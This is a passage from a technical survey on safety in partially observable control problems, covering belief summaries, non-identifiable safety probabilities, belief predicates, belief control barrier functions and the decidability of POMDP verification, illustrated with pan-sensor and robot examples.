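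Suppose sensor A gives one reading of the pan and then fails, and the uninformative sensor B replaces it. A summary that drops A's reading still predicts all later readings as well as the full history does, and it meets both P2a and P2b. But the summary gives a 0.1 probability that the pan is overheated, while the full history gives 0.31 if A read "hot" and 0.03 if A read "cold". Testing how well the summary predicts B's readings would not reveal this difference.

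Some summaries are designed to be the smallest that can predict the future. Causal states, for example, which are defined for uncontrolled random processes, merge all histories that lead to the same distribution over future observations. Using the smallest summary is a drawback for safety. A larger summary might keep A's reading by accident, but the smallest one always discards it, along with anything else about φ that will never affect a later observation.

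Training a latent only to predict its own next value, which is P2 alone, requires even less. A latent that is always zero predicts itself perfectly but contains no information. A world model that learns by predicting future latents instead of future images therefore needs another requirement to keep its latent informative, and what the latent retains depends on that requirement. If the requirement is to predict observations, the latent can still lose the pan's condition, as it did with the two sensors.

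The remedy is to predict the safety cost as well. Subramanian and colleagues describe one notion of equivalence that merges two beliefs only if they give the same distribution over future observations *and rewards* for every choice of future actions. With the safety cost as the reward, the beliefs 0.31 and 0.03 remain distinct.

### Learning without safety labels

A learner can predict a safety cost only if somebody recorded it. Otherwise, the data may not determine even the probability that the safety predicate φ holds, no matter how much data there is.

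In a hypothetical factory, sensor A takes 20 readings on each of a million pans. About 10% of the pans give mostly "hot" readings and the rest give mostly "cold" ones. From these readings, a learner can work out that there are two groups, how large each is, and how often a reading goes against its group, which is 20% of the time. It still can't tell which group is overheated, because two models give every possible record the same probability. In one, the sensor works as described and 10% of the pans are overheated. In the other, the sensor's wires are crossed, so overheated pans usually read "cold" and 90% of all pans are overheated.

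They differ on safety, though. After one "hot" reading, the probability of overheating is 0.31 under the first model and 0.69 under the second. The gap widens with more readings, and after three the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

There are other candidates besides these two. Let q(s) be the fraction of pans in group s that are overheated. The probability of overheating given the history is then Σₛ b(s) q(s). The recorded readings determine the belief b over the groups, but they don't constrain q, which could be anything from 0 to 1 for each group. Statisticians call such a quantity *non-identifiable* because models that assign it different values fit all possible data equally well.

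Measuring the temperature of some pans in each group would determine q, as would a reliable specification of sensor A. A hand-written POMDP avoids the problem by including such a specification: whoever writes it states what each hidden state means and how the sensor responds to it. The resulting probability is only as accurate as that specification. Labels like those Kim and colleagues used for their classifier replace the assumption with evidence, but only for histories like the labeled ones. With sensor B, even a million labels would establish only the overall rate of 10%.

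### Whether the system was ever unsafe

A requirement such as "the robot never enters the wet zone" concerns the whole run. The belief is about the present state, so it may not show whether an earlier state was unsafe.

Suppose a robot travels to a depot in two steps, without any observations on the way. It can take the road, which avoids the wet zone, or a narrow path, from which it slips into the zone with probability 0.2. Either way, it is certain to be at the depot after the second step:

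| Route | Belief after step 1 | Belief after step 2 | Probability of having always been safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Road: 1 | Depot: 1 | 1 |
| Path | Path: 0.8, wet zone: 0.2 | Depot: 1 | 0.8 |

After step 2, the belief is the same for both routes and φ is determined to be true. Yet the probability that the robot was safe throughout is 1 for one route and 0.8 for the other. This difference can be recovered from the history, which records the route the robot chose, but not from the belief, even though the belief keeps all of the history's information about the present state.

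The repair is to extend the hidden state with a flag that changes from 0 to 1 when the system first enters an unsafe state and then stays at 1. After the path, the belief over pairs of position and flag is (depot, 0) with probability 0.8 and (depot, 1) with probability 0.2. "Has always been safe" is now a predicate on the present state, so everything that holds for beliefs applies to it. The flag at most doubles the number of hidden states. An agent with a learned latent needs the same information in its training target, so each label has to record whether a violation occurred at any point in the run, not only at the end.

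The flag also determines when to apply the penalty for being unsafe. If each unsafe step adds a penalty of 1, the expected total is the expected *number* of unsafe steps, which can hide differences in risk. A system with a 10% chance of being unsafe for two steps has an expected total of 0.2, and so does a system with a 20% chance of being unsafe for one step, although the second is twice as likely to fail. If the penalty of 1 applies only when the flag changes, the expected total equals the probability of ever failing.

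### When the conditions hold only approximately

A learned latent won't meet P1 and P2 exactly. An *approximate information state*, as Subramanian and colleagues define it, comes with a model that predicts the expected reward to within ε and the distribution of the next latent to within δ, for every history and action. They measure δ with an integral probability metric, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the expected value of any function from a chosen class.

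For an agent that runs forever and discounts each further step by a factor γ, the value that the model calculates differs from the true optimal value by at most

α = (ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ)

Here ρ measures how sensitive the model's values are to errors in predicting the latent. The formula comes from α = ε + γρδ + γα, where the error from this step on is the sum of the error in the current reward, the effect of mispredicting the next latent, and the discounted error from the next step on. A policy that is optimal for the model falls short of the best possible policy by at most 2α.

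This applies to failure if we assign a cost of 1 when the flag changes, so that a failure t steps from now counts as γᵗ and the total lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and the latent is predicted without error, then α = 0.01/0.01 = 1. The true value is already known to lie in that range, so the bound is vacuous, as is the limit of 2 on the policy's shortfall.

The real error is not always much smaller than the bound. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.01 in each step and no observation ever reveals the failure. Let the latent always be zero and the model always predict a cost of zero. The expected cost in any step is at most 0.01, so ε = 0.01, and a constant latent is perfectly predictable, so δ = 0. The model gives a discounted failure cost of 0, but the true value is 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 0.50, and the system is certain to fail eventually.

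To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 in this value, ε would have to be 0.0001, again with no error in predicting the latent. If δ were 0.01 instead of zero, it alone could add 0.495 to α when the model's values span the range from 0 to 1. (This uses total variation distance as Subramanian and colleagues define it, which is twice the usual figure.)

The bound is more useful for a cost incurred at every unsafe step. The discounted total can then reach 100, so an error of 1 is only 1% of the range. But most safety requirements concern the bottom of that range, where an error of 1 is the difference between never being unsafe and being unsafe for one whole step.

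Compressing the belief itself, for example by rounding each probability to a multiple of 1/n, gives similar numbers. If rounding changes the belief by at most ε in total, and rewards are at most 1 in size, the bound on the policy's shortfall is 2ε/(1 − γ) + 6γε/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 this is 59,600ε, about 34 times tighter than an earlier bound that Subramanian and colleagues improve on. Even so, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 for a system with two hidden states would take about six million rounding levels. Far coarser rounding may do no harm in practice, but we can't establish that from this bound.

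The formula is also hard to apply to a trained network, because ε and δ must hold for every history and action, while a test set measures average errors. A network can be accurate on nearly all test histories and badly wrong on the few that precede an accident.

### The worst case instead of the average

Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2023), in *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems*, let disturbances take any value in a known bounded set, without assigning probabilities, and aim to minimise the highest cost that could occur in any step. To meet the two conditions on an information state in this setting, the summary must give the same worst-case cost as the history and the same set of possible next summaries.

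The counterpart of the belief is the *conditional range*, the set of all states consistent with the history, which is the set that LaValle tracks in his three-state example. Charge 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one, and the worst-case cost is 0 exactly when every state in the range is safe. An information state for this cost therefore preserves the answer to the question "Is safety guaranteed?". It need not preserve anything else about φ. It may even merge a history after which the state is certainly unsafe with one after which it is only possibly unsafe. (A second cost, charged for safe states, would separate "certainly unsafe" from "possibly unsafe".)

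If the objective is the highest cost over time, one violation counts the same as many, so planning a run that is safe throughout requires no failure flag. Checking afterwards whether the run was safe still requires one, because the conditional range covers only present states.

Approximation errors also behave differently. Dave and colleagues bound the policy's shortfall by 2α₀, where α is zero after the last step and the earlier values follow from

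αₜ = max(εₜ, αₜ₊₁ + Lₜ₊₁δₜ)

Here εₜ is the error in the worst-case cost, δₜ is the error in the set of possible next summaries, and Lₜ₊₁ measures how quickly the calculated value changes with the summary. Cost errors no longer add up. If ε is 0.01 in every step and δ is zero, α stays at 0.01 however long the run is. If the cost is the number of degrees by which a pan exceeds its limit, the policy's worst overshoot is at most 0.02 degrees higher than the best achievable.

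Errors in predicting the summary accumulate. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, α passes 1 after 100 steps. Dave and colleagues therefore advise reducing δ before ε. Their theorems also require the cost to change gradually with the disturbances, which a 0-or-1 cost does not do in a continuous system. A graded cost, such as the overshoot in degrees, meets this requirement, at least if the temperature itself changes gradually.

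Dave and colleagues show how to learn such a summary from recorded runs. They group the runs that share the same history and action, collect the observations that came next, and note the highest cost in each group. A recurrent network then learns to compress the history into a latent, and two other networks use the latent to predict that set of observations and that highest cost. The method needs the cost recorded at every step. If the cost depends on the pan's temperature and nobody measured the temperature, there is no highest cost to train on.

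*Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time Horizon* (Dave, Faros and colleagues, 2023) defines approximate information states for runs that never end, in problems where the agent observes its costs. The criterion is now the worst-case *total* cost, with discounting, so unobserved past costs would complicate the problem. Suppose two hidden conditions fit the history. Under one, the system has already incurred a cost of 10 and will incur no more, while under the other it has incurred nothing and has 10 still to come. Ignoring the discount, the worst total is 10, but adding the worst past cost to the worst future cost gives 20. A summary has to preserve which past costs go with which futures, much as the failure flag goes with the robot's position. If the agent observes its costs, it knows the past total and the difficulty disappears.

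Even with recorded costs, the learned worst case may not be the true one. An outcome with probability 0.001 has about a 37% chance of never occurring in 1,000 independent runs, and the set of possibilities learned from those runs would then omit it. Long histories make this worse because few runs share exactly the same history.

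## Safety predicates defined on beliefs

If the history leaves φ undetermined, an agent can't use "φ is true" as a condition for acting, because it can't check whether the condition holds. But it can check a condition on its own belief, such as "the probability that the pan is overheated is at most 5%", because the belief alone determines whether that condition holds. Jones, Schwager and Belta (2013), in *Technical Report*, call such a condition a *belief predicate* and write it as f(b) < 0, where f can be any function that assigns a number to a belief, so the designer has to choose one.

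### Four forms

The strictest belief predicate requires every state in the belief support to be safe. It is true exactly when φ is determined and true, and Junges and colleagues apply this standard. They point out that whether a winning policy exists depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Designers who know which transitions are possible can therefore determine whether a winning policy exists, even if they misestimate the probability of every one. However, a single unsafe state with a tiny probability makes the predicate false, which rules out sensor A.

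A second form tolerates some risk. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, add up the belief over the unsafe states and require the total to be at most λ:

Σ b(s) ≤ λ, summed over all unsafe states s

With λ = 0, this is the support condition again.

Tail-risk measures apply if safety depends on a margin, such as the distance to a wall or the number of degrees below a temperature limit. A negative margin is unsafe. *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (Vahs, Pek and Tumova, 2023) uses the *value at risk*, the largest value that the margin reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. Requiring the value at risk to be at least zero is equivalent to limiting the probability of a negative margin to at most δ. Because the value at risk is in metres or degrees, a controller can use it to measure how far the belief is from that limit.

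The value at risk does not depend on how far the worst cases exceed the limit. Suppose a pan is 10 degrees below its limit with probability 0.96 and above the limit with probability 0.04. Under one belief the excess is 1 degree, and under another it is 100 degrees. For δ = 0.05, the value at risk is 10 degrees under both beliefs. The *conditional value at risk* is the average margin over the worst 5% of cases. It is 1.2 degrees below the limit under the first belief and 78 degrees above it under the second, so only the second belief fails a requirement that this average stay below the limit. If φ is either true or false, there is no severity to average, and a limit on the conditional value at risk is again a limit on the probability.

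The last form requires the belief to be sharp, meaning that its entropy or variance is below a threshold. Here are three of the forms applied to the pan with sensor A:

| Readings | Probability of overheating | Every state in the support safe? | Probability at most 0.05? | Entropy below 0.2 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | No | No | No |
| One "cold" | 0.03 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three "hot" | 0.88 | No | No | No |
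| Six "hot" | 0.998 | No | No | Yes |

After six "hot" readings, the belief is very sharp, and the pan is almost certainly overheated. A sharp belief can therefore be unsafe, but designers can require beliefs to be both sharp and safe, so that the agent gathers information before it commits itself. The threshold for sharpness also matters. The prior has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, so with a threshold of 0.5 bits the belief would count as sharp before the first reading.

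### A true belief predicate and an overheated pan

Suppose an agent is allowed to lift the pan only if the probability that it is overheated is at most λ. With sensor B, that probability is 0.1 in every run, so the agent is never allowed to lift the pan if λ = 0.05 and always allowed to if λ = 0.15. When λ = 0.15, the belief predicate is true in every run, even though the pan is overheated in 10% of them.

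This is consistent with the guarantee. If the belief is correct, at most a fraction λ of the cases in which the predicate is true are unsafe, and here 10% are unsafe while λ is 15%. But the irreducible uncertainty is still 0.469 bits. λ determines whether the agent accepts the risk in all runs or in none, so no value of λ lets it avoid only the pans that are actually overheated.

Under either limit, the agent may lift the pan after a single "cold" reading from sensor A but not after a single "hot" one. It lifts the pan in 74% of runs, and the pan is overheated in 2.7% of those.

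Compression can make a belief predicate true when the full history would make it false. If the agent's latent discards sensor A's reading, the agent calculates a probability of 0.1 in every run and, at λ = 0.15, always lifts the pan. In 26% of runs the discarded reading was "hot", and with the full history the agent would have calculated 0.31 and stopped. An audit of the overall failure rate wouldn't reveal this, because 10% is still within the limit.

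### Risk per step and risk per run

Ahmadi and colleagues describe safety as keeping the probability of reaching an unsafe state below a constant, but their formula only requires that the probability of being unsafe at each time step be at most λ. The probability of being unsafe at some point during the run can therefore exceed λ.

If the risk is 1% at each of 100 steps, the risk for the run depends on how the steps are related:

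| How the steps are related | Probability of at least one violation |
|---|---|
| One fixed hidden variable makes all steps safe or all unsafe | 1% |
| The steps are independent | 63% |
| Exactly one step is unsafe, and each is equally likely to be the one | 100% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. The *union bound*, which adds up the risks of the individual steps, gives 100%. It holds however the steps are related, and the last row shows that we can't improve on it without further information. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% per run in every case would require a limit of 0.01% per step, which is a hundred times stricter than necessary if one fixed variable determines the outcome of every step. This is the case when the same pan is lifted ten times, which carries a 10% risk of lifting an overheated pan at least once, while lifting ten different pans once each carries a 65% risk.

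Using the failure flag from the depot example avoids the guesswork, because a limit on the probability that the flag is 1 at the last step also limits the probability of failure over the whole run.

A limit on the present belief also doesn't protect against a prediction gap. Suppose the worn cable from earlier has a 1% chance of snapping in each step. The probability that it has already snapped is 0 until it snaps and 1 afterwards, so "the probability of being unsafe now is at most 5%" is true until the cable fails. The limit has to apply to the belief *predicted* for the next step, before the next observation comes in. Here the predicted risk is 1%, so a 5% limit would still permit the action, and the probability of the cable snapping within 100 steps would again be 63%.

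### Languages for belief predicates

A full specification usually must define when a condition has to hold, for example "until the search is over" or "within two steps". Several formal languages combine these timing requirements with belief predicates.

Distribution temporal logic, which Jones and colleagues introduced, allows belief predicates and state predicates in the same formula. In their main example, a robot searches two rooms after a disaster and moves survivors out of unsafe ones. Noisy sensors report whether the current room is safe and whether there is a survivor in it. The robot's task ends once the following holds for both rooms, where i is the number of the room, ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

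H(safeᵢ) < 0.375 ∧ H(survivorᵢ) < 0.375 ∧ (room i is safe ∨ room i has no survivor)

The two entropies are properties of the robot's belief, while the part in brackets is about the actual rooms. POCTL*, an older logic for partially observable systems, can't express the entropy thresholds because it handles only linear functions of the belief.

Jones and colleagues' main result is a procedure that calculates the exact probability that a finished run satisfied the formula. The beliefs at each step are on record, so the truth of every belief predicate is known. The procedure then lists all sequences of hidden states that fit the actions and observations, and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy the rest of the formula. They left the design of policies to later work.

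Jones and colleagues used the procedure to compare two hand-written policies in 250 simulated runs of 16 steps. All survivors were safe at the end in 86% of runs when the robot changed rooms on a fixed schedule, and in 91.6% when it changed rooms once its entropy was low enough. The average calculated probabilities were 0.855 and 0.992, respectively, so the calculation for the better policy was about 7.6 percentage points above its success rate. The two figures needn't agree exactly, because a run can satisfy the formula before the last step, while they counted successes at the end.

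A *belief program* is a control program whose tests refer to the robot's belief, such as "keep searching while the probability of having found the coffee is below 1". Belle and Levesque proposed such programs in 2015, and Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), in *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, studied how to verify them before anyone runs them. One of their formulas concerns a robot at an unknown position h, with the coffee at position 2:

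P≥0.05 [F≤2 B(h = 2 : 1)]

B(h = 2 : 1) means that the robot believes with probability 1 that it is at position 2. F≤2 means "within two steps", and P≥0.05 means that this happens with probability at least 0.05. The inner probability is the robot's belief, and the outer one is the actual chance that the robot comes to hold it. Liu and Lakemeyer proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a formula holds if it sets no limit on the number of steps, even for two restricted classes of programs. An algorithm exists when the number of steps is limited, as it is here.

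*Belief-state queries* compare the probability of a condition with a threshold that may be left open. Bramblett and Srivastava (2024), in *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability*, give the example of a robot that has lost contact with its spaceship and doesn't know which of the two is broken. Every repair can cause new faults, and the user would rather risk repairing the robot than the ship. The first rule is therefore

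Pr[broken(robot)]_b > Θ₁ → repair the robot

If that condition is false but the probability that the ship is broken exceeds Θ₂, the robot repairs the ship. Otherwise, it waits. The user sets the order of the rules, and an algorithm chooses the thresholds that minimise the expected time to reach the goal.

Bramblett and Srivastava proved that, for a limited number of steps, the expected time is piecewise constant in the thresholds. Only finitely many beliefs can arise in that time, and moving a threshold changes nothing unless it passes one of them. After one reading from sensor A, the probability of overheating is either 0.03 or 0.31, so every threshold between these two values gives the same policy. With sensor B the only possible value is 0.1, so the only possible policies are "never" and "always", which the thresholds 0.05 and 0.15 gave. Their search algorithm finds the best thresholds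 with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. But it chooses thresholds for speed, not safety, so if the acceptable risk is 5%, the designer has to fix that threshold and leave only the others to the algorithm.

They also warn against rewarding an agent for what it believes, because this can lead to *wireheading*, where the agent earns reward by manipulating its own belief instead of achieving the goal. A limit on beliefs can create a milder version of this problem. Suppose the probability of overheating is 0.04 and the rule requires at most 0.05. A "hot" reading from sensor A would raise the probability to 0.14, so the agent can keep the predicate true by not reading the sensor. Also requiring the entropy to be below 0.2 bits would remove this option, because the entropy at 0.04 is 0.24 bits and the agent would have to take a reading before it may act.

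### Belief control barrier functions

A controller can also enforce a belief predicate while the robot is moving. The standard tool for known states is the *control barrier function*, a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The controller may use only those controls that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −h

The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly h is allowed to fall, and at the boundary it is not allowed to fall at all. The controller picks the permitted control closest to the one the pilot or planner commanded.

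Vahs and colleagues replace the state with the belief. They assume that the belief is Gaussian, so that its mean and covariance describe it completely, and use the value at risk as the barrier function. One of their examples is a drone that moves along a line towards a wall at position 2, with an allowed collision probability of 10%. If the belief about its position has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the barrier function is

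h(b) = 2 − μ − 1.28σ

The factor is 1.28 because a Gaussian variable is more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 10% of the time. With σ = 0.5, the mean may be at most 1.36. When the drone's position is less certain, σ is larger and the drone has to stay further from the wall.

Between measurements, the belief changes smoothly and predictably, and a controller that satisfies the inequality keeps it in the safe set. A measurement changes the belief in a single jump, without changing the drone's position. It reduces σ, but it may also move μ towards the wall, which the controller can't predict. For a collision limit of 1%, a prior variance of 0.3 and a sensor noise variance of 0.1, Vahs and colleagues calculate that a measurement makes h(b) negative with probability at most 9%.

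To make such jumps less harmful, the controller keeps the belief far enough from the boundary that a single measurement pushes it out of the safe set with probability at most ε. If a measurement still pushes it out, the controller steers the belief back, but the drone may leave the safe region in the meantime. In 100 simulated runs past an obstacle, a wheeled robot had no collisions with ε = 0.01 and one without the extra distance. Two competing methods had three collisions each.

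In a physical experiment, a drone had to stay inside a box with 95% probability while a fan blew at it and a human operator tried to steer it out. The drone measured only its velocity, so the uncertainty about its position kept growing. It stayed inside the box and moved closer to the centre as the uncertainty grew. If the uncertainty keeps growing, it will eventually be so large compared with the box that even a belief centred in the middle violates the 95% requirement.

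The guarantee depends on the filter that computes the belief. Vahs and colleagues use an extended Kalman filter, which approximates motion and sensors as linear and assumes Gaussian noise with a known spread. Its belief is exact only for linear systems. They leave the mismatch between the modelled and the true belief to future work. Their limit also applies at each moment rather than to the whole flight.

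Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (2023) does not require the belief to be Gaussian, and *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (2025) handles sensors whose noise depends on the state. In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) represent the belief as a set of sample points (particles) and extend the method to an unknown and changing number of moving objects. They derive an explicit condition under which a measurement keeps the belief in the safe set, and test the method underwater.

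### Correct checks on wrong beliefs

The argument for belief predicates is that an agent can check them at every step and a controller can enforce them, as the drone's controller did. With sensor B, the agent cannot check "the pan is not overheated" and a controller cannot enforce it.

The objection to these predicates is that they certify the agent's estimate rather than the pan's actual state. With sensor B, the observer from earlier who puts the probability of overheating at 1% instead of 10% never corrects that estimate, so a limit of 5% allows lifting in every run. The failure rate is then 10%, twice the limit, even though the software calculates correctly.

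Liu and Lakemeyer's coffee robot shows the same problem with a wrong sensor model. The robot believes that it is equally likely to start at position 0 or 1, and each move has an equal chance of taking it one unit east or leaving it in place. Its sensor gives a false positive 10% of the time when the robot is one unit away from the coffee, which is at position 2, but the robot believes that the sensor is perfect. After one move, the robot assigns probability 1/4 to being at position 2, and a positive reading raises this to 1. If it actually started at 0, however, it can't have got beyond position 1. In that case, with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, it reaches position 1, gets a false positive and becomes certain that it is at position 2. Even the strictest belief predicate fails here, because the wrong sensor model has removed the robot's true position from the support of its belief.

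One reply is to replace the single belief with a set of beliefs, one for each combination of prior and sensor model that the designers consider possible, and to require the predicate to hold for all of them. Liu and Lakemeyer's logic already allows this. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of distributions, and a statement about belief is true only if it is true of every distribution in the set. Ahmadi and colleagues also allow a set of initial beliefs.

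Suppose the designers know only that the prior probability of overheating is between 0.01 and 0.2 and that sensor A is right between 70% and 90% of the time. One "cold" reading lowers the highest probability in the set from 0.2 to 0.10, and a second lowers it to 0.04. With a limit of 0.05, the agent has to wait for two "cold" readings, where the original model required one. With sensor B, the range stays at 0.01 to 0.2, so the agent is not allowed to lift the pan even with a limit of 0.15.

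A larger set protects against more mistakes but also forbids more actions. If the set includes every possible prior, it includes one that gives overheating a probability of 1, and no reading can lower that. The predicate is then true only if every state consistent with the history is safe, which is the worst-case test on the conditional range. A smaller set protects only if it contains a model close enough to the truth. If the coffee robot had considered a hundred priors but no sensor model with false positives, it could still have become certain it was at position 2 while standing at position 1.

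## What formal verification can prove under partial observation

Formal verification covers every run in advance, whereas an agent checks a belief predicate one belief at a time. A program takes the POMDP and tries to prove a statement such as "whatever policy the agent follows, the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most 0.1". *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) restricts the policies in such a statement to those that rely on observations. Without that restriction, the result is often too pessimistic because it includes policies that use hidden information. In a game like Mastermind, for example, it would include a player who wins at once by seeing the secret code, which no real player can see.

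A verifier can also try to prove that a safe policy exists. It then needs the lowest failure probability over all policies instead of the highest.

### The belief MDP

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a POMDP whose state the agent can see. Every POMDP has a *belief MDP*, whose states are the agent's beliefs and whose transitions update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. The highest probability of reaching a bad state is the same in the belief MDP as in the POMDP, so ordinary MDP algorithms could compute it if the belief MDP were finite.

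The set of reachable beliefs is usually infinite. With sensor A, the odds that the pan is overheated are 4ᵏ to 9, where k is the number of "hot" readings minus the number of "cold" ones, so every integer k gives a different belief. With sensor B, the belief is always 0.1, so the verifier has almost nothing to compute. An agent that lifts the pan lifts an overheated one with probability 0.1. Verification can therefore be trivial even when the predicate stays undetermined forever, because the verifier only has to find a probability.

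Each belief has finitely many successors, so limiting the number of steps makes the problem finite. Discounting the future also makes the problem easier, but Bork and colleagues consider it inadequate for some safety analyses because it understates late failures. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a failure certain to happen at step 500 counts for less than 0.01.

### What no algorithm can decide

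No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether the highest probability of reaching a bad state, over an unlimited number of steps, is at most λ. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) traces undecidability results of this kind to Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), among others. These results hold even for agents that receive no information.

A program can eventually detect any system whose probability of reaching a bad state exceeds λ. For any number of steps n, it can compute the highest probability of reaching a bad state within n steps, which rises towards the true value as n grows. If the true value exceeds λ, some n will prove it, but if the true value is at most λ, the search never ends. No second program can eventually confirm safety for every safe system, because running the two together would decide whether any given system is safe, which is impossible. Every correct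 verifier therefore fails to give an answer for some safe systems.

*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that even approximating the highest probability to within a fixed error is undecidable. The n-step probabilities are lower bounds that always converge to it. If a method also produced upper bounds that always converged, a program could stop once the two were close enough. Undecidability rules out such a method, so on some models the upper bounds will stay too high however long the computer runs.

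One difficulty is that there may be no best policy. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, give an example in which each step of waiting has a 1/2 probability of causing a hidden change. Acting after the change earns a reward of 1, and acting before it earns nothing. An agent that waits n steps has an expected reward of 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. Theorists therefore distinguish *almost-sure* success, where some policy succeeds with probability exactly 1, from *limit-sure* success, where policies can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

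Asadi and colleagues summarise the known results as follows. A *parity* objective can express any of the usual requirements on infinite runs, such as "enter the wet zone only finitely often". "Exponential" means that some algorithm runs in time at most exponential in the size of the model.

| Question | Reaching a target, any POMDP | Parity objective, any POMDP | Either objective, revealing POMDP |
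|---|---|---|---|
| Can some policy succeed with probability 1? | Exponential | Undecidable | Exponential |
| Can policies get arbitrarily close to 1? | Undecidable | Undecidable | Exponential |
| What is the best probability, approximately? | Undecidable | Undecidable | Exponential |

### Searching over belief supports

The one decidable question for general POMDPs covers the strict standard of Junges and colleagues, which requires the agent to reach the target with probability 1 and enter bad states with probability 0. Only the belief support matters here, so the verifier can replace the infinite belief MDP with a finite one whose states are supports. But n hidden states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 supports, and one benchmark used by Junges and colleagues has 816 states and 7.7 × 10²⁵ supports.

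They avoid listing the supports by using a *satisfiability solver*, a program that looks for values of variables that make a set of logical constraints true. The search works as follows:

1. The solver looks for a policy that chooses actions from the current observation alone. The variables record which actions the policy takes after each observation and which states it can reach.
2. The constraints rule out every policy that can reach a bad state, and require a path to the target from every state that the policy can reach.
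3. If the solver finds a policy, the reachable states that share an observation form a winning support. The algorithm adds a shortcut, which lets later policies switch to this one from that support.
4. The algorithm repeats the search until the solver finds no new winning support.

The shortcuts let simple policies combine into ones that need memory. In a small maze, three cells look the same to a robot. It must go south from the middle cell to reach the target, but north from the two outer cells, because traps lie south of them. No policy based only on the current observation wins from the outer cells. But the solver can find a winning policy for the corners above them, so going north and then following that policy wins from the outer cells.

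Junges and colleagues tested the method on 12 models of robots moving on grids, with 37 to 13,021 states. It finished on all of them, in 2 to 753 seconds. Standard model checking of the support MDP finished on only three within 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The search is sound, so every support it reports as winning is winning, but it can miss some winning supports. On the benchmarks where the comparison was available, the winning regions it found matched the largest possible ones.

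The result can serve as a *shield*, which blocks any action that might take the agent out of the winning region. Even an agent that chooses at random among the allowed actions never reaches a bad state, and it reaches the target with probability 1.

For the pan, no shield will ever allow lifting, even with sensor A, because "overheated" never leaves the support.

Supports also fail for more complicated requirements. Suppose an agent handles an endless series of pans with sensor A and must lift infinitely many of them, but only finitely many overheated ones. It can do this by lifting its first pan when "cold" readings lead "hot" ones by one, its second when they lead by two, and so on, and discarding any pan whose "hot" readings come to outnumber its "cold" ones. A pan lifted at a lead of k is overheated with probability 1/(1 + 9 × 4ᵏ). The expected number of overheated pans over infinitely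 many lifts is therefore about 0.04, so with probability 1 the agent lifts finitely many of them. But the support is the same at every lift, so an analysis of supports can't distinguish this policy from one that always lifts after a single "cold" reading. Belly and colleagues construct a similar example, in which a winning policy exists but the support MDP has none.

### What revealing POMDPs assume

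To make the analysis of supports correct, Belly and colleagues then require that the agent sometimes learn the exact state. They call a POMDP *weakly revealing* if, under every policy, the support shrinks to a single state infinitely often with probability 1. It is *strongly revealing* if every possible transition can also occur with a signal that identifies the new state with certainty. The table's last column refers to the strong version.

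The tiger problem becomes strongly revealing if the outcome of opening a door is visible and there are two additional signals, one that can occur only when the tiger is on the left and one that can occur only when it is on the right. Even if these signals are very rare, an agent that keeps listening will with probability 1 eventually learn where the tiger is.

For strongly revealing POMDPs, Belly and colleagues prove that the support MDP gives the correct answer to every almost-sure question with a parity objective. Under weak revelation, this holds for simpler objectives, including "infinitely often" or "only finitely often" on its own, but combined requirements like the one in the pan series are undecidable.

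Asadi and colleagues extend the results for strongly revealing POMDPs to probabilities below 1. They prove that a best policy always exists, so limit-sure and almost-sure success coincide. They also prove that an algorithm can approximate the best probability in exponential time. The proof replaces the original objective with one in which the agent must reach a winning state and know that it has reached it. Revelations make the belief likely to collapse to a single state within a bounded number of steps, so the approximation needs only a finite horizon. With revelations, the agent in Bork, Katoen and Quatmann's example could wait for a signal that the hidden change has happened and then earn the reward with probability 1.

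The assumption rules out a safety variable that stays hidden, because the support can't be a single state while φ is undetermined. With sensor B, φ is undetermined after every history, so the pan problem isn't even weakly revealing. Sensor A doesn't satisfy the assumption either, because every reading is possible under both conditions.

A POMDP can also violate the assumption for reasons unrelated to safety. For the cart with the unobserved cargo temperature, we can check the speed limit, but the support never shrinks to one state. Even when the assumption holds, a revelation may come too late to help. For a weakly revealing POMDP with ten states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, Belly and colleagues' general bound guarantees a revelation within 1,023 steps with probability at least 10⁻¹⁰²³. This is a worst-case bound, but they also construct models that need exponentially many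 steps.

For POMDPs that are not revealing, Belly and colleagues propose an optimistic analysis. The verifier adds a small probability of revealing the state at each transition and solves the modified model. If no policy succeeds with probability 1 in the modified model, none does in the original either, because an agent in the modified model could ignore the extra signals. But finding such a policy in the modified model does not show that one exists in the original. Suppose the task is to lift the pan if it is fine and discard it if it is overheated. If sensor B revealed the pan's condition once in a million readings, an agent could wait for that reading and succeed with probability 1. With the real sensor B, the best policy fails 10% of the time.

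### Bounds from above and below

If the acceptable probability of failure is greater than zero, the verifier can try to bound the true probability from above and below. Bork and colleagues compute an upper bound on the highest probability of reaching a bad state by building a finite MDP in which that probability is at least as high.

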